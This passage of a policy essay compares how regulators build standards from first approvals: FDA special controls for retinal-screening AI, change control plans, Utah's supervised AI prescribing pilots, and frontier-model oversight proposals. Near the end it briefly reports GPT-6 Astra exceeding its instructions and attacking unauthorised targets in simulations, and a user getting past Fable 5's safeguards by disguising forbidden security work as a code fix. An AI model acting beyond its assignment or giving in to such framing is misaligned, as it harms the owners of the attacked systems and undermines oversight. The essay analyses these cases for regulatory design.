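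There is good reason for this, because the category covers software for any retinal disease, and missing a disease that can blind someone within days is much worse than missing one that takes years. But the rule doesn't specify what result is good enough for the second company's product. The company can ask the FDA through a pre-submission, and it can look up the targets the agency accepted from IDx, the first company, in the decision summary. Those targets are a precedent but not a legal requirement.

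### What a successor had to show

AEYE-DS, made by AEYE Health, entered the same category in November 2022. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's trials. The first trial looks a lot like IDx's. Operators without experience used the same model of camera, with up to three attempts before eye drops and three after. Three experts who hadn't seen the software's results graded professionally taken images on the same scale.

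The special controls don't require three graders or that camera. AEYE Health presumably followed the earlier trial's design because the FDA had already accepted it, so the two sides wouldn't have to argue over a new one.

| | IDx-DR | AEYE-DS, first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity goal | 85% target, 75% to rule out | 82% |
| Specificity goal | 82.5% target, 77.5% to rule out | 87% |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 93.0% (83.3% to 97.2%) |
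| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 91.4% (88.2% to 93.7%) |
| Analysed participants with the disease | 198 | About 57, judging by the reported percentages |
| Photographs per eye | 2 | 1 |

It is hard to tell whether AEYE, the second company, faced an easier test than IDx. Its sensitivity goal was three points below IDx's target, but its specificity goal was higher. The Innolitics summary of AEYE's first clearance gives the criteria only as "Sensitivity > 82%, Specificity > 87%". If the FDA required AEYE's whole confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 82%, AEYE faced the stricter test, since IDx only had to rule out 75%. The results of AEYE's first trial are consistent with that reading, but the FDA also cleared a handheld-camera version in 2024, even though the sensitivity interval extended below 82% in both handheld trials.

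AEYE-DS may be more accurate than IDx-DR, as Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say, but the two sensitivity intervals overlap widely, and the one for AEYE-DS is based on fewer than a third as many patients with the disease. The trials also recruited differently, because IDx sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through its trial. The special controls required both companies to measure the same things, which is an improvement on the patchy public evidence for many other AI devices. But comparing the results directly would require testing both programs on the same patients.

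IDx-DR has had such a comparison. In June 2022 the FDA cleared an updated version based on a new analysis of data from the original trial, according to Innolitics. The update found 87.7% of cases and correctly ruled out the disease in 90.1% of healthy patients, almost the same as before. Reusing the data was cheap and allowed a fair comparison of the two versions. But each reuse gives developers another chance to fit the software to those images. An outside body could hold the images and run the software on them, much as the contractor did in 2017.

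### Agreeing on updates before they exist

The special controls required makers of retinal software to define which changes were big enough to need a new application. The FDA now also lets a company get approval for such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan submitted with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

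A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. An earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into data handling, retraining, performance evaluation and release of the update.

For the stroke software, a plan might work like this:

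- **Changes:** The company will retrain the software every six months on scans from hospitals that have started using it. It won't add new conditions for the software to detect.
- **Protocol:** An outside laboratory will test each new version on scans that the company has never seen. The company will release a version only if it finds at least 90% of strokes and does no worse than the current one on any make of scanner.
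- **Assessment:** New scans could improve the software at some hospitals and make it worse at others, which is why the laboratory tests each make of scanner separately.

If a version found 93% of strokes overall but did worse than the current one on an older scanner, the company couldn't release it under the plan. If the company wanted the software to find brain tumours too, it would have to go back to the FDA.

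A change control plan is a negotiated standard for versions of a product that don't exist yet. It can cover every retrained version for years, whereas a special protocol agreement covers one trial of one drug. The plan also settles which updates need a new review, a question China's chatbot rules leave unclear.

The weakness is that the company has to foresee its own changes, which is realistic for a program that will keep doing the same job with better data, but less so when the developer doesn't know what the next version will be able to do. The FDA also doesn't review each update, so a poor test in the protocol can let through a series of bad versions.

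### Utah's agreement with Nolla Health

Utah is trying another way to turn agreements into rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state regulations for one AI product, for a limited time and under supervision. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

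1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It lasts twelve months from the day the service opens. Nolla proposed the safety protocol, which became part of the contract, and all the parties must sign any amendment. The company can't use the exemption for anything outside its proposal, and it can't disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. The state specifies that the agreement is not an approval or endorsement of the technology, but the agreement does much of what an approval does, because Nolla needed the state's signature before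 it could start.

The three stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, which doesn't measure how well it treated them. Unless the safety protocol adds a limit on errors, the AI could reach the second stage after performing poorly on its first hundred patients, provided that the physician had corrected its mistakes.

Even a perfect record over 100 patients would be modest evidence of safety. An AI that makes a harmful choice for one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100. By the 500th patient, the chance of a clean record would be below 1%, so the second stage would almost certainly reveal a problem that common, but it could easily miss a rarer one. An AI that made a harmful choice for one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without making one.

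For acne creams this may be acceptable, since a bad choice usually does limited harm. A state that wanted to use the same stages for heart medicines would need larger numbers and a pass mark at each stage. For example, it could let a system advance only if the physician had rejected no more than two of its first 100 prescriptions, and none for an error that could have put the patient in hospital. A system that failed would need another 100 patients under full review.

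How the physician reviews the AI's suggestion would also matter, because a doctor who sees it before choosing a treatment may approve it out of habit. The graders in the IDx-DR trial worked without seeing the software's answer, and a physician could likewise write down a treatment before looking at the AI's.

An earlier Utah agreement tied its stages more closely to the type of decision. It covered Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers would sample about 10%. A good record with blood pressure tablets therefore didn't exempt the AI from the initial review for another class of drug.

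That agreement caused a dispute over who should have been consulted. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the January agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more in vetting this pilot and future ones. According to Hooper Lundy, when reviewers compared the AI's decisions with those of the supervising clinicians, the incidents they reported carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. These findings are reassuring about the AI so far, but they don't address the board's complaint about the process.

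Utah plans to learn from these pilots before it changes the law for everyone. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes a plan to gather data and eventually present them to legislators. Under De Novo, the FDA creates the rule on the day it authorises the first device. Utah will have up to a year of experience with real patients before deciding on a general rule, but the legislature doesn't have to act on that experience, and a second company could get quite different terms in the meantime.

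### From principles to rules for frontier models

Schuett and colleagues proposed a comparable path for frontier AI in 2024. Lawmakers would begin with broad principles, for example that developers must make their systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely monitor each developer's compliance, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As everyone learned which practices worked, regulators would turn more of them into specific rules. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

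All three were still plausible in late 2026, which is a problem for the second half of the plan because regulators can write the specific rules only once practices settle, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic moved from specific rules to a general one when it replaced its fixed tests with a duty to argue that its models are safe. The first half also has a drawback, because a vague principle leaves developers guessing what officials want, as in the American reviews of 2026.

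The pace of releases is another difficulty. The FDA had about two years to see how its special controls worked with IDx-DR before it cleared the first competitor in that category, EyeArt, in 2020. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a path in which the regulator's power grows over time. Developers first share the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent bodies such as government AI institutes also run the tests. Eventually regulators use those tests to decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model, and can ask for more testing or better safeguards before they agree. This would lead to approval regulation, with the advantage that officials would see many results before they had to refuse anyone. But the plan is mostly about who gets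 to decide, and doesn't explain how the regulator would work out what result is good enough.

Belfield also relies on computing power to identify the models that need review, and expects only a few companies to train such models, each once or twice a year. He accepts that his proposals would be less compelling if more efficient methods broke the link between computing power and capability.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

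The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes keeping the review under Executive Order 14409 but changing two parts of it. The director of the NSA currently sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The federation wants research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who understand cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

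The other change is that NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. So far officials have cleared partners privately, case by case. Published criteria would turn those decisions into a rule that any hospital or power company could read, without revealing the partners' names.

The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. A more serious objection is that the research centres are independent of developers but not of the government. The Department of Defense sponsors several of them, and they might hesitate to tell it that a model it wants to use is dangerous, or that one it wants to restrict is harmless. The assessors would also check models against a threshold that stays classified. Their work could show that officials had applied the threshold correctly, but outsiders still couldn't judge whether it was the right one.

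### Private standard-setters

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to write the rules, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one. If that body certified that the developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models.

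Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and nobody yet knows which approach is best, so several oversight bodies should compete. These bodies would oversee companies instead of individual models. He points out that many legal thresholds based on training computation failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. A rule that applies to a company covers whatever the company builds next, including models it uses only internally.

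The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient body. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against this, with the government overseeing the bodies it authorises. But to notice that a body has become too lenient, the government needs to know roughly what an adequate test looks like, and the scheme was supposed to supply that knowledge. The reward would also deprive people harmed by misuse of a way to get compensation, and remove one of the reasons developers now have for being careful.

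The FRONTIER AI Act, the bill in Congress, would require outside assessments. Like the FDA's special controls for retinal software, these would fix part of the procedure for everyone without setting a pass mark. But the FDA wrote its controls after seeing a successful trial. Without a tested method to follow, two assessors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

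### What if the next model doesn't resemble the last?

All these proposals depend to some extent on one model's review being useful for the next. In retinal screening it was, because so little changed between IDx-DR and AEYE-DS. Both programs did the same job, screening for the same disease, which doctors graded on the same scale. Experts could also judge who was ill by looking at better photographs, so the correct answers didn't depend on either company.

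Frontier models offer less of this. Suppose the US government had treated the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026 as a De Novo case and written special controls from it. One control might have required every developer to test whether a model does forbidden security work when the user describes it as an ordinary request to fix code. That would have been a sensible test for GPT-5.6 a few weeks later. But because the Fable 5 problem was a user getting around the safeguards, the test would have done little to prepare officials for GPT-6 Astra, which itself went beyond its instructions and attacked targets outside its assignment in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

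A control that describes the harm would have lasted longer than one that describes the trick. A requirement to measure how often the model attacks systems that nobody authorised it to attack would cover both cases, whoever starts the attack. The retinal controls similarly require a maker to measure missed cases under real conditions of use, whatever algorithm it has chosen.

The regulator would also need a way to tell when the existing controls no longer fit. The 510(k) route excludes devices whose purpose or technology differs too much from those on sale, and these may need their own De Novo request. For frontier models, the regulator could judge the difference by test results. If a model did far better than any earlier one on a hacking test, or did something in testing that no existing control covered, the developer and the regulator would have to agree on new tests before release. Otherwise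 the existing controls would be enough.

Change control plans could handle the smaller steps. A developer might get advance permission to release cheaper versions of an approved model, or to make it refuse fewer harmless requests, as long as each version passed the agreed tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The plan would not cover a newly trained model, or an update that made the model much better at something the plan hadn't mentioned. The developer would discover such an improvement only if the protocol required it to test for abilities it wasn't trying to improve.
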